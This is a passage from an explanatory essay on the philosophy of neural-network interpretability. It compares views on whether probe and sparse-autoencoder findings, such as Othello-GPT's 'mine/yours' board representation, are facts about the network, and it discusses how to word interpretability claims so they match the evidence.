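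### What all the descriptions share

If several descriptions fit equally well, we could count as facts only what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who argued in 1905 that scientific revolutions may replace the entities in a theory while certain relations between them persist. They read identifiability results as establishing what every equivalent description preserves, not that one description's variables are the real ones. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for example, describe the same triangle.

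This view doesn't count anything that depends on an arbitrary choice as a fact about the network. Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its outputs unchanged, so what a single coordinate encodes isn't a fact about the network, though it can be a fact that the network has a subspace with a certain role.

Researchers still have to decide which re-descriptions of a network count as equivalent. An engineer who wants to store activations at low precision has to know about the few coordinates with huge values, so for that purpose a rotated network is not equivalent to the original. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on the task. Separating two classes of input with a linear boundary requires knowing the activations only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the right subspace, while editing one piece of knowledge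 requires the individual elements. They also warn that researchers who accept only transformations that suit human concepts may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour.

### Facts about a network and a probe

We can avoid choosing a class of re-descriptions by saying what each finding is relative to. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil. Whether it is soluble depends on the solvent, but its solubility in water is still a fact. On this view, decodability is likewise a property of a network and a probe family together, and anyone with the network can check it.

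Joshi and colleagues offer a similar example. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same. The difference shows up only near a magnet, but the magnet doesn't create it. In the same way, a linear probe and a nonlinear one can give different results for the same activations without either being wrong.

The statement of a finding should also include the inputs used, because a linear probe for colour can succeed when black is to move and fail when white is.

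The weakness of this view is that it allows too many facts, since every probe family, however contrived, yields its own. The view gives no way to tell which of these facts matter for explaining the network. A defender can reply that physics also has infinitely many frames of reference, and physicists pick one to suit the problem.

### Descriptions as tools

After comparing sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds, Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features the model really uses. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories that can be divided again.

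The pragmatists William James and John Dewey held that two theories don't really disagree if it makes no practical difference which one is true. On this view, two dictionaries that are equally good for predicting and controlling a model don't really disagree either. Neel Nanda and others proposed a research programme in this spirit in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. This approach is attractive when the usual internal scores are uninformative, as when a dictionary reconstructs activations well but misses most of the known features.

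Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. Suppose a probe detects deceptive answers in a test set because they are longer than the honest ones. The probe is useful where that pattern holds, but it will miss short deceptive answers. To predict when it will fail, we need to know something about what it detects.

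A researcher's purpose can determine which question to ask, but not the answer. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant makes a related point about maps. If I use a map of Lisbon to find my way around Brussels, I am misusing it, and my intention doesn't make it a bad map of Brussels. If users alone decided what a model or map represents, misuse would be impossible. Ruyant proposes that shared norms of appropriate use decide this instead.

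### When there is no further fact

Other philosophers think that some disagreements about content have no right answer, even for someone who knows everything. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Pointing at a rabbit won't settle which, because it also means pointing at its parts. Quine argued that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that there is no further fact about which is right.

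Donald Davidson extended the problem from words to beliefs, which an interpreter has to work out at the same time as the meanings of words. He compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers can record the same facts, and did not think it made interpretation arbitrary.

In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every data point, even after we add a list of exceptions. Two people can see different patterns in the same data, accept different exceptions, and both win money by betting on their predictions. Dennett saw no need for a deeper fact about which of them is right.

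We can apply Dennett's test to Othello. If 53% of squares are empty and the rest are equally likely to hold either player's disc, stating the contents of all 64 squares takes about 94 bits, treating each square separately. Someone who has the activations and a probe only needs a list of the probe's mistakes. That list takes about 3 bits for the linear probe that uses "mine" and "yours", which is 99.6% accurate, and about 7 bits for the nonlinear black-and-white probe, which is 98.7% accurate. These figures assume that mistakes are equally likely on every square. They also leave out the bits needed to describe the probes, which would favour the linear one further. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, but the linear probe's pattern has fewer exceptions.

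Quine's and Davidson's interpreters could use only behaviour as evidence. Researchers can also look inside a network, which should rule out many rival interpretations. It may not rule out all of them, since an unrestricted alignment map can match the network to any algorithm that solves the task.

### Seeing from a perspective

Perspectival realists hold that scientific knowledge always comes from some point of view but is still knowledge of the world. Ronald Giere's main example, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), is colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor and can tell apart some reds and greens that look alike to people with two. What each group sees depends on the surface, the light and the eye, and neither group is simply wrong. Giere thought instruments and theories work similarly, because each responds to only some aspects of a thing.

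So far this resembles the view that decodability is a fact about a network and a probe. But a perspectival realist adds that different probes give partial views of the same network, so their findings must be compatible. Michela Massimi explicitly requires that a claim scientists make from one perspective also stand up to assessment from others, so no claim can be justified solely from the perspective that produced it.

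### How the views judge two findings

The Othello board is about as solid a finding as interpretability has produced. For a shakier one, take a latent that Paulo and Belrose found in a dictionary for Pythia 160M. It responds to words such as "the" in formal and legal writing, including disclaimers and licences, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting when it is active. They paired it with a latent from a second run that responds to punctuation and short linking words. The two had an alignment of only 0.27. (Paulo and Belrose picked the pair because one description scored well and the other badly, so it is an extreme case.)

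| View | The Othello board | The legal-language latent |
|---|---|---|
| one true set of features | the network has its own variables, and labels can be right or wrong about them | the second run missed a feature, or the first produced a spurious one |
| what all descriptions share | "mine" and "yours" stay linearly decodable in every basis, but not after every nonlinear change | its place in the dictionary does not survive a change of seed |
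| facts about a network and a probe | both teams' accuracy figures are true | it responds to these words, whatever other dictionaries contain |
| descriptions as tools | "mine" and "yours" make interventions easier; black and white suit a diagram for spectators | worth keeping if it helps someone find legal text |
| partly indeterminate content | no fact separates "mine" from "the same colour as the player to move" | "legal" and "formal" may fit equally well |
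| perspectival realism | the two sets of labels give partial views of one board | the second dictionary should offer some way to check it |

The indeterminacy in the Othello case is harmless, because a disc is "mine" in exactly the positions where its colour matches the player's. Other readings can be tested. If someone suggested that the network's label for "yours" means "a disc I could still capture", the network's activations for corner squares would be evidence for or against this, because corner discs can never be captured. Researchers therefore have to argue whether content is indeterminate for each pair of readings, rather than assume it is whenever they disagree.

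The views on the latent differ partly because they concern different claims. One claim is that a certain direction and threshold pick out these words in the activations of Pythia 160M. A run with a new seed can't make that false, because anyone can copy the latent from the first dictionary, apply it to the network again and see it respond to the same words. The other claim is that the network itself treats legal language as a unit. The second run is evidence about this claim, but it isn't decisive, since it may have missed something.

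Researchers could test the second claim further by stitching the latent into the second dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did with dictionaries of different sizes, to see whether that dictionary was missing something. They could then remove the latent's contribution from the network's activations and check whether the network's predictions get worse specifically on legal text. Neither result would prove that the network has one true list of features, but the results would give believers and sceptics evidence to debate beyond the meaning of "feature".

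In these two cases, treating findings as facts about a network and a probe leads to the safest conclusions, because new labels and new seeds can't overturn them. Those conclusions also explain the least about how the network works. The other views aim at fuller explanations, which require evidence from interventions.

### From features to beliefs

We could not tell from a list of active features what a model takes to be true or what it is trying to do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we would also need to know whether the system believes it or has it as a goal, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose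 goal is to start a war.

Philosophers call states such as beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to something that could be true or false. Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability*, which explains AI systems in terms of these attitudes. He sets *thought logging*, keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes, as a long-term challenge. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. To avoid a dispute about minds, he defines attitudes broadly enough that a thermostat has them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

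The problem goes back to David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could use all the physical facts about a man called Karl to work out what he believes, desires and means. Nobody has all those facts about Karl, but Chalmers says researchers have nearly all the facts about an AI system's algorithm. They still need a theory to derive contents from those facts. Most theories appeal to information, to use, or to both (the first two of Harding's criteria). In Othello-GPT, probes provide evidence of information and interventions evidence of use, so Chalmers takes the network to have attitudes to the state of the board.

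Larger models are harder to interpret. One sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, including separate ones for just over half of London's 32 boroughs. Chalmers thinks there cannot be a separate latent for every proposition, so researchers also need to find out how a model combines concepts. Feng and colleagues made a start on this in 2024. They trained probes to find names and countries in a text, and another probe to detect which name the model had bound to which country. Together, the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

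Even complete knowledge of a network's algorithm might not settle what its states mean. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. He argued that people there mean their own liquid when they say "water", even if they are exactly like us on the inside. If he was right, what a model represents depends partly on its surroundings. "This model represents water" would then be another relative fact, about a model and its environment together rather than about what researchers know. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the evidence, or restricting the log to content that depends only on the system's internal states.

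Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence can distinguish belief from similar attitudes. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may *accept* that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Both guide action, and a probe for truth could be detecting either. It might also be detecting what most experts think, if the labelled examples don't separate that from truth.

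They argue that researchers can only tell these apart by varying the situation and watching what the system does. For a language model, that means varying its instructions and training, the kinds of prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which researchers studying weakly electric fish at first applied electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, the researchers realised that prey produces a much more local signal. When they imitated it, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

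This advice suits systems that do many things, but Othello-GPT only predicts moves, and its predictions have no stakes for researchers to vary. There may therefore be no fact about whether it believes, rather than accepts, that a square is black. Behaviour couldn't replace the internal evidence either, since Quine started from behaviour alone and concluded that rival translations would fit it. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, and Chalmers's appeal to use allows for behavioural evidence, so they and Chalmers disagree mainly about which kind of evidence should come first.

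### Wording a claim to fit its evidence

Researchers can report a result without settling these disputes, as long as they don't claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues ask them to state what quantity they measured, which interventions they made, and which alternative descriptions fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researchers can report that effect for the conditions they tested. They still can't call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model might have the same effect.

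Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence showed. The figure is rough, since it depends on how much one reads into verbs such as "encodes". But the problem is easy to recognise in a sentence like this one:

> Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" and uses this representation to find the legal moves.

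The sentence suggests that the network has one definite set of directions for the board and always relies on them. A version that stays within the evidence would be longer:

Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations predict whether a square is "mine", "yours" or empty with up to 99.6% accuracy on the positions tested. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations, to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, changes the predicted moves to fit the new board, with 0.10 errors on average. At best, the probe results identify a square's three directions only up to a shared vector, because adding the same vector to all three leaves the probe's predictions unchanged.

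The last sentence gives the class of equivalent descriptions. For each square, the probe compares three scores, $w_{\text{mine}} \cdot h$, $w_{\text{yours}} \cdot h$ and $w_{\text{empty}} \cdot h$. If we add the same vector $v$ to all three directions, each score becomes

$$(w + v) \cdot h = w \cdot h + v \cdot h.$$

All three scores rise or fall by the same amount, so the probe picks the same label with the same probabilities. We therefore can't use its accuracy to identify "the direction for an empty square". The difference $w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{yours}}$ stays the same, because $v$ cancels.

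Interventions can narrow the class further. Adding $w_{\text{mine}} + v$ to an activation may affect later layers differently from adding $w_{\text{mine}}$, even though both directions belong to equally good probes. The intervention results support the directions that Nanda and colleagues added, and we would need new experiments to know how many other directions work as well.

The longer version can also be true even if the network doesn't need the board for every move, and the network's behaviour late in the game suggests that it may not. The longer version will still be true if somebody finds better labels than "mine" and "yours", but the short one may turn out to be wrong.
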